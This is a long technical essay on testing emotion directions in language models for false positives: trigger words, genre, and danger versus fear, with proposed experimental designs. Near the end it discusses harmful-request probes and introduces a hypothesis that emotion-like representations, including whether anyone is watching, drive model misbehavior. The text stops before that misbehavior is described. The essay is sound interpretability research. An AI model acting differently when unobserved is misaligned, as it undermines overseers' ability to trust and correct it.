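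These passages may well be emotional, so the peaks aren't necessarily false positives. But the digit in the example comes before "overjoyed", and Gemma's activation at a token can't depend on later tokens. If the digit's high score reflects joy, it must come from earlier text or from the model's predictions about what follows. A reader who saw the whole sentence might wrongly attribute the score to "overjoyed".

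Closely related directions also peak in the same places. Eight of the ten directions in the joy family have the same top peak, a placeholder digit in one conversation. Hollowell writes that the fear family, at its peaks, behaves like "a single racing-heart detector". The top 20 windows for each of sixteen fear directions contain only 72 distinct peaks out of a possible 320, and "frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 windows.

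Someone labeling passages has 72 peaks to judge across the sixteen lists. One misleading passage can add an error to many directions, so averaging the sixteen error rates would give a false impression of precision. It is safer to label each distinct passage once and to resample whole documents when computing the error bars.

#### Why the emotion word is seldom the peak

Activation peaked on the emotion word in nine of the 148 top documents that contained it (6.1%). Hollowell takes this as evidence that the single highest token is a poor guide to where the emotion is.

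The 6.1% figure is less damaging than it seems, because it is far above chance. In a 1,150-token document where the word occurs once, a randomly chosen token would match it less than 0.1% of the time. There is also no particular reason to expect the direction to peak on the word, since the prompt for the stories forbade it and Hollowell found no violations in the 300 stories checked by hand. A direction computed from descriptions of racing hearts and shaking hands might be expected to score highest on similar descriptions.

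The low rate is weak evidence against one kind of false positive, because a direction that merely detected the name of its emotion would have peaked on that word much more often. It doesn't show how the direction responds to the word in a neutral sentence, which would require a separate test.

### When a peak on punctuation is a correct reading

Language models sometimes store information about a clause at the punctuation mark that ends it. Tigges and colleagues found this for sentiment in 2023 and called it the "summarization motif". Their clearest experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation.

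The researchers ran Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on pairs of stories with the characters' preferences swapped, and copied parts of its internal activity from one story into the other. They held the attention pattern fixed, so the model kept attending to the same tokens. Swapping the activity at phrases such as "John hates parties", but not at the punctuation, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Swapping it only at the punctuation reduced that preference by 37%, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. When the researchers inserted 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the periods became slightly more important than the phrases.

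They found the same thing in real movie reviews. They took reviews that the model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from the activations at every token, which reduced accuracy from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%). Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half the full drop, while removing random directions at every token changed it by less than 1%. The peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), replicated the main findings in several other model families, including Gemma.

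A high fear score on the comma after "she heard the door open behind her" may correctly reflect the clause. A tester should therefore grade the passage, especially the text before the token, rather than the comma alone. This explanation doesn't apply to a high score on a comma in an engine patent, where there is no fear to summarize.

The sentiment results show that peaks on punctuation can carry meaning, but they don't show that Gemma's emotion peaks do. Sentiment is a single contrast, and the movie-review task required the model to use it. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even sentiment may not fit into one direction. The random directions in Hollowell's control also peaked on punctuation and numerals, so such peaks can occur without any emotion to summarize.

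#### The experiment that would decide

Hollowell proposes removing the emotion directions only at punctuation, numerals and similar positions in natural text, then checking whether this changes the scores across the rest of the passage and the model's later output. If it does, the model was using the information at those positions; if not, the peaks are more likely to be incidental. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on these directions.

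Tokens exchange information through attention inside each layer, so removing a direction from commas after layer 31 can't affect the layer-31 scores of other tokens. To test whether those scores depend on the commas, an experimenter would have to start removing the direction at an earlier layer. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every layer.

The experiment also needs a fair comparison, such as removing random directions at the same positions. Khan and colleagues point out that removing one set of directions can change the activations more than removing another, even when both sets have the same number of dimensions. In their sentiment classification experiments, they adjusted the removal strength for each text so that removing the emotion directions and removing the random ones changed the activations by the same relative amount.

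Removing the emotion directions from Qwen2.5 lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random directions did in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On movie reviews the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues removed the directions at all text tokens, so their results don't separate the effect at punctuation from the effect at words. The results do suggest that an effect confined to punctuation could be small, and that detecting it might take far more than the 600 examples they used per dataset.

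Even if the model does use the information at commas in emotional passages, a high score on a comma in a tax form could still be a false positive. Measuring how often that happens requires labeled neutral text.

### The missing false positive rate

The 52.6% and 48.4% describe the kinds of tokens on which the highest scores fall, and the 6.1% is how often the peak coincides with a particular word. None of these figures is a false positive rate on a neutral corpus. The natural documents in both sweeps included emotional ones, and nobody labeled a random sample from above a threshold. The separations between story scores and natural-text scores allow a rough calculation, as in the previous section, but they don't replace such labels.

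No 2026 study appears to report this rate for emotion directions, although several have used neutral text for other purposes. Khan and colleagues used 12,810 neutral Reddit comments to find the components to remove from their directions. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used 96 neutral passages to clean a direction for positive versus negative feeling, and to decide how strongly to push the model along it. Scores on these texts could understate the rate, because the researchers had already made the directions insensitive to much of the variation in them. A new set as large as Khan and colleagues' would be big enough to test for a false positive rate below 0.1%.

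*Whether, Not Which* (2026) comes closest to counting off-target activations. It tests whether a classifier trained to tell emotional from neutral text is simply responding to vivid writing. The test used 24 neutral narratives, written by hand to match the emotional ones in length, sensory detail and narrative richness. The classifier classified none of them as emotional, and the average probability it assigned to that label was 0.04.

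This result is encouraging because vivid neutral stories are a harder test than recipes or schedules. But with no errors in 24 texts, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is still 12%, even if the texts count as a random sample of such stories. The result also comes from a classifier trained with neutral examples. Researchers usually compute emotion directions by comparing emotions with one another, so these directions may not do as well.

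*Gemotions*, a replication on the open model Gemma 4 31B, illustrates why average scores can't fill the gap. It projected 5,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M onto the 171 directions. "Reflective", "lonely", "desperate", "grief-stricken" and "heartbroken" had the highest average scores in both collections, in the same order, and their scores differed by at most 0.003 between the two. The project presents this as external validation, but the constant offset in each direction's scores is a more likely explanation, since loneliness and desperation are unlikely to be the leading emotions both in a broad collection of documents and in people's requests to chatbots.

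## Testing whether single words set off a direction

In Hollowell's sweep of Gemma, the "desperate" direction often peaked on contractions such as "don't". The contractions may have raised the score, or something else the passages had in common may have raised it. A sweep can't show which, because words and situations occur together in ordinary documents. To find out whether a word raises the score on its own, a tester has to write passages in which the word and the emotion vary independently.

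### The two-by-two design

The test needs four kinds of passage, with the emotion present or absent and the trigger word present or absent. Here is one set for a fear direction and the word "panic":

| | "Panic" present | "Panic" absent |
|---|---|---|
| Fear present | "A stranger was forcing the front door while she read about kernel panics." | "A stranger was forcing the front door while she read about kernel updates." |
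| Fear absent | "A courier was waiting at the front door while she read about kernel panics." | "A courier was waiting at the front door while she read about kernel updates." |

The top row counts as fear under Sofroniew and colleagues' broad claim, which includes situations likely to provoke an emotion. If a direction responds to meaning, both sentences about the stranger should score higher on it than both sentences about the courier. If the courier sentence with "panics" scores above the threshold and the one with "updates" doesn't, the word "panics" has caused a false positive.

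A tester who only wants to measure false positives can use the bottom row alone, with many different triggers. These can be danger words in technical use or emotion words that the text merely mentions:

| Trigger | Word without emotion | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| hazard | "In the regression table, the hazard ratio has two decimal places." | "In the regression table, the odds ratio has two decimal places." |
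| panic | "On this page of the manual, kernel panic codes appear in bold." | "On this page of the manual, kernel version codes appear in bold." |
| risk | "Column D of the bank's spreadsheet lists risk-weighted assets." | "Column D of the bank's spreadsheet lists fixed-rate assets." |
| fatal | "The log viewer prints each fatal error on a separate line." | "The log viewer prints each syntax error on a separate line." |
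| afraid | "The word 'afraid' has six letters." | "The word 'around' has six letters." |
| anger | "In the word list, 'anger' comes before 'angle'." | "In the word list, 'angel' comes before 'angle'." |

The test sentences are deliberately dull so that only their wording, and not the situation they describe, is likely to set off the direction. A report that a drug quadruples the hazard of death describes a danger, even though it mentions no frightened person. The "terrified" direction rose in response to a dangerous dose of Tylenol in a message with no word for fear, so a high score on the drug report might have nothing to do with the word "hazard".

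More possible triggers can be found from the direction itself. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied each direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token predictions, to see which tokens it promotes. The "afraid" direction most strongly promoted "panic" and "terror", and "desperate" promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt". On Gemma, Hollowell found "shock" at the top of the list for "surprised". These lists show which words a direction promotes in the output, not which input words activate it, so they only supply candidates to test, such as "shock absorber" or a table of bankrupt firms by year.

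The tester also has to decide where to read the score. The model processes "hazard" in "hazard ratio" before it processes "ratio", so if the sentence begins with the phrase, a high score at "hazard" may be a reasonable response to a word that usually means danger. The sentences above therefore establish the technical context first. A word's effect can also appear after the word, since Tigges and colleagues found that models summarize sentiment at names as well as at punctuation. It might even appear before the word, because a model that has just read "kernel" may already be predicting "panic". The safest approach is to save the scores at every token and report them for the trigger word, the end of the sentence and the whole passage.

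### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes many such sets, subtracts the direction's offset, and obtains these average scores. The numbers are hypothetical.

| | Word present | Word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion present | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Emotion absent | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The effect of the emotion is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the word is the average difference between the columns:

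$$\text{emotion effect}=\frac{(3.0-1.5)+(2.4-0.2)}{2}=1.85,$$

$$\text{word effect}=\frac{(3.0-2.4)+(1.5-0.2)}{2}=0.95.$$

The interaction is the word's effect in emotional passages minus its effect in neutral ones:

$$\text{interaction}=(3.0-2.4)-(1.5-0.2)=-0.7.$$

The emotion matters about twice as much as the word. The word adds 1.3 to a neutral passage but only 0.6 to an emotional one. Deleting "panic" from frightened passages and measuring the drop would therefore show less than half of the effect the word has in neutral text, where false positives occur.

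With a threshold of 1.0, the average neutral passage containing the word is a false positive. The error rate also depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in all four cells, these shares of passages score above the threshold:

| Passage | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and word | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Emotion only | 99.7% | 79% |
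| Word only | 84% | 16% |
| Neither | 5.5% | 0.02% |

The false positive rate for a neutral corpus depends on how common the trigger words are. If 1% of the passages contain one, the rate is 6.3% at a threshold of 1.0, and passages with a trigger account for 13% of the errors. At a threshold of 2.0, the rate falls to 0.17%, but passages with a trigger account for 91% of the errors. A strict threshold can therefore produce very few false positives on general text but many more on an archive where trigger words are common. If half the passages in a collection of crash reports contained a trigger, the false positive rate would be 45% at a threshold of 1.0 and 8% at 2.0.

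The tester should report a separate rate for each trigger word, because an average of 16% could mean that every word occasionally causes an error or that a few words nearly always do. A hundred sentences about kernel panics test only one trigger word, so error bars should come from resampling trigger words rather than sentences.

Comparing each passage only with its own twin isn't enough. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which used 450 matched pairs to study probes for harmful requests, points out that harmful requests can score above their harmless twins even when the two groups' scores overlap. The same can happen with emotions. Suppose the emotional and neutral passages score 2.4 and 0.9 in one pair, and 0.8 and 0.1 in another. The emotional passage scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch both emotional passages also flags the neutral one at 0.9.

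### Emotion without the word

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the 192 emotional stories in AIPsy-Affect to test the opposite problem, whether a model can detect an emotion that the text never names. The stories cover eight emotions in six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal and medical failure, with four stories for each combination. A story about rage can't contain "furious", its synonyms, related forms such as "fury", or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the stories with a list of emotion words and a sentiment tool, and rewrote any that either one flagged.

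Each story has a neutral version with the same characters, objects and setting, and a similar length and sentence structure. In the story about the college fund, the betrayed father has thrown the papers across the floor, and he picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers on the table, and he picks up the phone to check the account online. The two versions have 82 and 81 words.

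*Whether, Not Which*, also by Keeman, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on an earlier set of 96 emotional stories and their 96 neutral twins. Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the emotional stories from the neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen emotional story scores above a randomly chosen neutral one.) The classifiers reached this AUROC within the first 9% to 38% of each model's layers.

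Naming the emotion was harder. Classifiers choosing among eight emotions had an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 on 80 texts that contained emotion words, and 0.933 to 0.989 on the stories without such words. The drop was 1% to 7%, and was largest in the smallest models. The missing words may not explain the whole drop, because the 80 texts came from a crowdsourced collection and were not controlled for topic.

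Keeman also applied classifiers trained on one set of texts to the other. Classifiers trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the stories without them. Classifiers trained on the stories scored higher in every model, with 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. This fits Keeman's explanation that the classifiers trained on texts with emotion words had learned to rely partly on those words.

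Keeman concludes that the results falsify the hypothesis that models merely spot keywords. The results show that the classifiers can work without emotion words, but not that these words have no effect on them. The stories have emotion without the word, their twins have neither, and the crowdsourced texts have both. Neither these texts nor the four parts of the larger dataset include the word without the emotion. In the worked example, a direction with average scores of 2.4 and 0.2 would get an AUROC of 0.999 on Keeman's test, but at a threshold of 1.0 it would still flag 84% of the neutral passages that contain a trigger.

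The results also come from classifiers trained with neutral examples, not from emotion directions. Each story appeared in a prompt that asked the model to name the emotion, and Keeman read the activations at the colon after "Answer". Ordinary documents don't include a prompt like this to help an emotion direction detect the emotion.

A little evidence suggests that contrastive directions can also detect emotions that the text doesn't name. Sofroniew and colleagues used twelve prompts that describe situations, such as a break-in, without naming the target emotion, and the matching directions generally scored high. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeated this test on Llama 3.1 8B, and the right emotion ranked first for nine of the twelve prompts. However, the prompts avoid emotion words less strictly than Keeman's stories do. The prompt for "loving" contains "grateful", and the one for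 "guilty" ends with "I feel terrible".

### The words that remain

Removing the name of an emotion leaves the vocabulary that usually goes with it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word embeddings to test how much this vocabulary reveals. These embeddings give each word a single vector, computed from the words it tends to occur near, so "panic" has the same vector in a thriller as in a computer manual. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of each story's words, ignoring their order, and computed emotion directions from these averages much as Sofroniew and colleagues did from Claude's activations.

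Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the stories for another replication, following the original prompt for twelve emotions. On topics not used to compute the directions, the averaged vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of embeddings. Classifying the stories with these vectors gave the right emotion for 41% to 51% of them, compared with 8% for random guessing. Barenholtz also made directions from the vectors of the twelve emotion words alone, and these still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

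Banning the emotion word doesn't show that a direction responds to meaning. Barenholtz points to the original study's example story for "desperate", in which a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. Words for such events often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text.

Keeman's neutral twins control for vocabulary better, because they share characters and objects with the emotional stories, but they don't remove every difference. VADER, a tool that scores sentiment from a word list, gave the two groups significantly different scores, partly because words such as "death" and "died" appear in the emotional stories. Keeman replies that VADER's scores don't match the intended emotions, since the typical score was negative for amazement and slightly positive for rage. That is a good argument against using VADER to name the emotion, but a classifier that only has to separate emotional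 from neutral stories can use any consistent difference in vocabulary. The classifier's perfect scores in early layers, where the model has done little to process context, are consistent with this.

In a small experiment on GPT-2, Magee (2026), in *does gpt 2 have a fear direction*, computed a fear direction from 40 pairs of situations described without emotion words, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop and at the edge of a meadow. The direction separated ten held-out pairs without overlap at every layer, including the first. Magee notes that it might track threat or arousal instead of fear. Because the separation was already present at the first layer, it may also depend heavily on words such as "rooftop" and "midnight".

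Barenholtz recommends running static embeddings on the same texts whenever someone reports that a model represents a property. This baseline takes little computing and would be a useful addition to the two-by-two test, because static vectors can't use context to tell a kernel panic from a person's panic. If neutral uses of the word activate the model's direction about as strongly, relative to emotional passages, as they activate the static baseline, the model's use of context isn't reducing the false positives.

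The list of triggers should also include words that often accompany the emotion. For example, "Pound the veal flat, then let the onions sweat" isn't about fear, but it uses "pound" and "sweat", and stories about fear often describe pounding hearts and sweating palms.

### How the response to words changes with depth

Before its first layer, a language model looks up a static embedding for each token. A direction computed from these embeddings is purely a word detector, because a token's score can't depend on its context. Hollowell computed all 171 directions this way from Gemma's embeddings, using the same stories and the same procedure as for layer 31, and compared the two sets:

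| Measure | Embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first principal component with human ratings of pleasantness (valence) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second with human ratings of intensity (arousal) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

The pattern of similarities among the 171 directions was also much the same in the two sets (0.88, where 1 means identical). The first twelve layers averaged 0.89, hardly more than the embeddings. Most of the remaining change happened between layers 22 and 26.

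A sensible arrangement of the emotion directions, with "afraid" next to "scared" and pleasant emotions opposite unpleasant ones, is not evidence that the directions respond to more than single words, or that they produce false positives. The arrangement describes only how the directions relate to one another. A direction at layer 31 could keep its place in that arrangement and still give "panic" a low score after "kernel".

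The negation test by Sofroniew and colleagues gives more direct evidence about false positives because it measures scores in context. At the emotion word, the score was far lower for "not feeling" an emotion than for "feeling" it, but only in the late layers. This suggests that the early layers respond to the word itself and the late layers to its meaning in the sentence.

The result also depends on which token is measured. The early layers distinguished the two versions at "now", the last word of the user's statement, but only later layers did so at the colon before the model's reply. A tester who uses an early layer, or measures only at the emotion word, may therefore find more false positives than one who measures a later layer at the end of the sentence.

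In the published work on contrastive directions, negated sentences are the closest test of an emotion word without the emotion. They are imperfect because someone who says they aren't afraid is still talking about fear, whereas a sentence that counts the letters in "afraid" isn't. Sofroniew and colleagues also report how the scores change, but not how many negated sentences would exceed a threshold.

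### Danger words in technical text

No published study appears to have measured how often an emotion direction responds to risk or danger vocabulary in technical text, such as "hazard ratio", "kernel panic", "risk-weighted assets" or "fatal error".

Simpler tools do make this kind of mistake. VADER reacted to words such as "error" and "block" in the emotion-free technical narratives in Keeman's dataset. Probes for harmful requests make it too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions, although their accuracy on held-out examples from the training datasets was above 98%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports similar errors, such as mistaking a discussion of game strategy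 for harmful intent.

Trigger words may not cause all of these errors. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged most of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o reworded them, the classifiers correctly classified at least 83% as harmless. Phrasing alone can therefore trigger a probe, and separating its effect from that of a trigger word requires neutral sentences with the same phrasing but without the word.

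The 40% to 80% range isn't an estimate for a fear direction, because a classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests can rely on any word that is more common in one group. The recipe for emotion directions controls for topic and excludes the emotion's name, but we can't tell from those controls how a direction will respond to "hazard" in a regression table.

Choosing a late layer may not solve the problem either. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared harm-related words with neutral counterparts and found that in one model, Qwen3.5-4B, the harm-related words acquired their effect on a direction that controls refusal in the late layers.

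## Testing whether genre or situation sets off a direction

A word test compares sentences of the same genre, so it can't show whether a direction responds to genre. Short stories might score higher on the "afraid" direction than contracts, even when neither contains fear. A direction might also respond to a situation that usually accompanies the emotion, such as danger. Neither error depends on a particular word, so word tests could miss both.

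### How genre gets into a direction

The method of Sofroniew and colleagues removes whatever its short stories have in common, but stories about different emotions also differ in style. Stories about playful characters contain banter, and stories about sleepy characters use slow sentences, so the "playful" and "sleepy" directions may partly represent writing style. Hollowell describes the four emotions that stood out most from natural text, including "playful" and "sleepy", as having a distinctive register.

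The neutral texts in the recipe are dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for help, for example with code or a history question. Removing their main components reduced the variance in Hollowell's vectors by 18%. But those components describe how assistant dialogues differ from one another, which may not include how a story differs from a safety manual.

Genre can also distort the comparison between stories and natural text. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average activation over the stories for all 171 emotions, $m$ the average over ordinary text, and $u_e$ the cleaned vector $\tilde v_e$ scaled to length one. The gap between an emotion's own stories and ordinary text is then

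$$(\mu_e-m)\cdot u_e=\lVert\tilde v_e\rVert+(\bar\mu-m)\cdot u_e .$$

The vector's length, $\lVert\tilde v_e\rVert$, measures how far the stories about this emotion are from the average story. The other term measures how far Claude's stories in general are from ordinary text, and a story about a different emotion would get the same boost from it. Hollowell doesn't report the two terms separately. "Playful" has one of the longest vectors, and "troubled" and "upset" have some of the shortest, which matches their ranking by separation. So vector length probably explains much of the ranking, but the general difference between stories and other text could account for part of every gap.

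Chat format may also be a genre cue. Sofroniew and colleagues compared scores at the end of a user's message with scores at the colon before the assistant's reply. The "loving" score rose substantially at the colon in all eight of their test conversations, including one about a boring sales report and one about 3,000-year-old honey. They suggest that the model was preparing a caring response. That may be right, but the reply about the report was only cheerful, and a tester who checked the text for expressions of love would count the score as off-target.

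Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also change these scores. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after post-training and found that scores rose for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and fell for "playful" and "exuberant". The changes on neutral questions correlated at 0.90 with the changes on emotionally challenging ones. A false positive rate measured on a base model reading chats may therefore be wrong for the assistant built from it.

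### A test across genres

The basic test is to run emotion-free passages from several genres through the model and compare their false positive rates at a single threshold.

1. Choose some everyday topics and write a passage on each topic in every genre, keeping the lengths similar. If every genre covers the same topics, a difference between genres can't come from the choice of topics.
2. Have readers who can't see the scores confirm that the passages contain no emotion, under the definition fixed in advance. Safety manuals need particular care, because a warning about electrocution describes a situation likely to provoke fear. Warnings should form a separate group.
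3. Set the threshold on a separate mixture of neutral texts, and report the false positive rate for each genre.
4. Run the chats again without the speaker labels, and put some of the other passages inside a chat. This separates the effect of the format from the effect of the content.
5. Add emotional passages in every genre. A genre that lowers all scores will have few false positives, but the detector will also miss more of the emotion in it.

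The table shows how much a modest shift in average score can change the share of passages that exceed a threshold. It gives a sample of each genre on one topic, with hypothetical average scores in standard deviations above or below news. The rates assume that each genre's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and that 1% of news passages exceed the threshold.

| Genre | Sample | Average score | False positive rate |
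|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | "Ana took the elevator to the fourth floor and hung up her coat." | +1.0 | 9.2% |
| Chat | A user asks how many floors a hotel elevator usually serves. | +0.5 | 3.4% |
| News | "The library's second elevator will open on Monday." | 0 | 1.0% |
| Safety manual | "Record the date of each elevator inspection in the logbook." | 0 | 1.0% |
| Legal text | "The Landlord shall service the elevator once in each calendar year." | −0.5 | 0.24% |
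| Code | `floors = sorted(set(calls))` | −1.0 | 0.04% |

The average false-positive rate is 2.5%, but fiction produces about 200 times as many false positives as code. A test with 300 passages per genre would easily detect the high rate in fiction. It couldn't reliably detect the difference between news and legal text, because the expected counts are only three false positives for news and about one for legal text.

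No published study appears to report such rates for emotion directions. The closest evidence comes from a control for vivid writing, a comparison of text sources, and studies of how directions change with the texts used to compute them.

### Vivid writing without emotion

The 24 vivid, emotion-free narratives in *Whether, Not Which* cover subjects such as watchmaking, canal locks, morning markets and cave formations. They averaged 105 words, against 116 for the emotional stories, and had similar sentence structure. The classifier read layer 10 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and gave each text a probability of being emotional:

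| Texts | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| Emotional stories | 0.999 |
| Their neutral twins | 0.001 |
| Vivid narratives, all 24 | 0.040 |
| Routine processes | 0.003 |
| Technical and mechanical | 0.012 |
| Commercial and urban | 0.030 |
| Natural environments | 0.113 |

Among the vivid narratives, a description of a salt flat scored highest, at 0.34, perhaps because a barren landscape has gloomy associations. At the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed any context, the average was 0.32 and some narratives exceeded the cutoff of 0.5. The average fell below 0.17 by layer 7, so processing the text seems to correct many errors that the vocabulary alone would cause.

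The result rules out vividness, length and sensory detail as the main explanation for the classifier's success. The contrast between 0.999 and 0.04 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier had been trained on the emotional stories and had never seen the vivid narratives. Its rejection of all 24 new texts is fairer evidence.

The control doesn't rule out a response to high stakes. The vivid narratives contain no human stakes, relationships, moral weight, urgency or physical danger. The neutral twins contain people, such as the father and brother with the college fund, but little is at stake for them. A classifier that detected whether something important is at stake for somebody could do as well on all three sets as one that detected emotion.

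In four of the six models in the same study, activations clustered more by whether a text came from the crowdsourced set or the psychologist's set than by which emotion it contained. The sets differ both in style and in whether they use emotion words, and the study doesn't show how much each difference contributes. The clustering also doesn't prove that the sets differ along an emotion direction, since they could be far apart along an unrelated one.

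Keeman later doubled the number of vivid narratives to 48, adding subjects such as a lathe machining brass. A genre test could use these as its descriptive prose, but it would still need news, legal text, code and neutral fiction about people.

### Comparing sources of natural text

Hollowell found that the highest scores on Gemma did not come disproportionately from any of the four sources of natural text. Each source's share of the top passages roughly matched its share of the tokens, and the average score was, if anything, slightly lower on LMSYS chats than on the other sources.

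This makes it unlikely that a single source produced most of the extreme scores, but it is weak evidence about genre. The Pile alone contains many kinds of writing, and nobody separated the emotional passages from the neutral ones. Hollowell also reports the result only in words, because the mix of sources among the highest scores depends heavily on which documents were sampled.

An average over all the directions could hide large genre effects. The 171 vectors are constructed to add up to zero before each is divided by its length, so a genre that raises the fear directions will tend to lower others. Fiction could raise "afraid" and lower "bored" while the average barely moved. A useful comparison would report scores separately for each direction and source, using only passages that readers had judged neutral.

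### How elicitation changes a direction

If genre enters a direction through the texts used to compute it, different texts should give a different direction. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares two ways of eliciting emotions. In comprehension mode, the model reads short third-person passages that describe an emotion. In generation mode, the model writes emotional stories, and the researcher records its activations partway through.

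For each method, Jeong measured the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors, then correlated the two methods' similarities within each model. The correlation was 0.091 for Mistral 7B and 0.355 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Jeong instead used comprehension mode alone to compare models from five different families, the correlations between families were much higher, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92.

The type of text may not explain all of this. Within generation mode, changing eight implementation choices, including the number of samples, the layer and the token position, reduced the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03 in both models. The measure also compares how the emotions are arranged, not how their directions respond to neutral text. Still, the false positive rate for one direction may not hold for a direction with the same name that was elicited differently.

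Sofroniew and colleagues found better agreement in Claude. They computed a second set of vectors from dialogues and compared its scores with those of the story-based vectors on prompts with implicit emotional content. The two sets shared 66% of their variance on average across emotions, so they could still make different errors. Presenting the original stories as the assistant's reply to a user hardly changed the vectors.

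*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) isolated the effect of the prompt more cleanly, although it computed directions for a different concept, whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. It combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

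Adding more tasks could not fix this. Noël estimated how reliably the scores would rank models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With one framing and unlimited tasks, reliability would approach only 0.021, but with unlimited framings it would approach 0.541. The emotion recipe resembles the one-framing design, because it has 1,200 stories per emotion but only one story prompt.

The problem is probably less severe for emotions. Noël's two groups of texts were framed differently, so the direction included that difference. The emotion recipe uses the same prompt for all 171 emotions, so only effects that differ between emotions remain. Nobody has measured how large those effects are.

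Hollowell proposes regenerating the stories with another model or using human-written ones, and cites conflicting evidence about the effect. Van der Ben and colleagues found that emotion vectors matched human ratings of intensity better with one story collection, peaking at 0.41 to 0.45, than with another, peaking at 0.17 to 0.21. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that vectors from different datasets were nearly interchangeable.

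To find out what causes false positives, researchers could compute the fear direction separately from stories, letters, news reports and forum posts, then apply all four versions to the same neutral passages. If a passage about a hallway exceeds the threshold only for the story version, the story genre is the likely cause. If it exceeds the threshold for all four, the cause is more likely something that accompanies fear in every genre, such as danger.

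### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues varied the situation by changing only a number in a template, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". They read the scores just before the assistant's reply. The "afraid" score rose as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

Neither surface wording nor genre can explain the rise in "terrified", because the two versions share nearly every token and have the same format and length. In the version with the cheerful user, the early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit that changed, so "terrified" rose only after the model had combined the number with the drug. A tester could rule out a response to large numbers alone by adding a harmless template, such as one about the number of steps walked in a day.

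The test can't separate fear from recognized danger. The larger dose is more dangerous, would worry a reader more, and is likely to make the assistant's reply express more concern. Any of these could raise the score. All three are on-target under the broad claim that Sofroniew and colleagues make, so the test supports that claim. It gives much less support to the narrower claim that the direction detects somebody's fear.

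To separate fear from danger, a tester needs passages in which each occurs without the other:

| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is afraid | "Priya saw the crack spreading across the ice and could not make her legs move." | "Priya knew that the spider was rubber and still could not make herself touch it." |
| Nobody is afraid | "Priya hummed as she skated, and behind her a crack spread across the ice." | "Priya hummed as she skated, and behind her a friend tied his laces." |

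If the passage about the humming skater near the crack scores as high as the one about the frightened skater, danger is enough to activate the direction. If the passage about the rubber spider scores no higher than the one about the friend's laces, fear without danger isn't enough to activate it, and "danger" would be a better name for the direction.

The existing test material has no texts that contain danger but no fear. Keeman's six kinds of situation let a tester distinguish a response to rage from one to financial betrayal, but the neutral versions remove threat and loss along with the emotion. The rooftop and meadow pairs used to derive the GPT-2 fear direction have the same problem. The held-out pairs couldn't separate fear from threat or arousal either, because their frightening scenes were also threatening.

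The "surprised" direction is ambiguous in the same way as fear. It rose on phrases such as "However" and "I don't see" when Claude noticed that a user had forgotten to attach a contract. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it may respond broadly to violated assumptions. This might also help explain why Hollowell found "surprised" and "desperate" peaking on words like "didn't" and "couldn't", which often describe failed expectations and blocked options. It wouldn't explain the peaks on citations and figure references.

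### Emotion or situation

Peiris states this ambiguity as two competing hypotheses about why emotion directions predict and change a model's behavior. The functional-emotions hypothesis is that the model represents desperation and that this representation drives its behavior. The situational-context hypothesis is that the model represents features of the situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Under this second hypothesis, an emotion direction captures only the part of the representation that correlates with how people write about emotions.

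The directions could miss much of a situation. Since the 171 vectors add up to zero, they span at most 170 dimensions. Gemma's activations have 4,608, so at least 4,438 dimensions have no effect on any of the emotion scores. Peiris argues that some of what matters for behavior may lie in those dimensions.

The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report on a later model. Peiris discusses three kinds of misbehavior:

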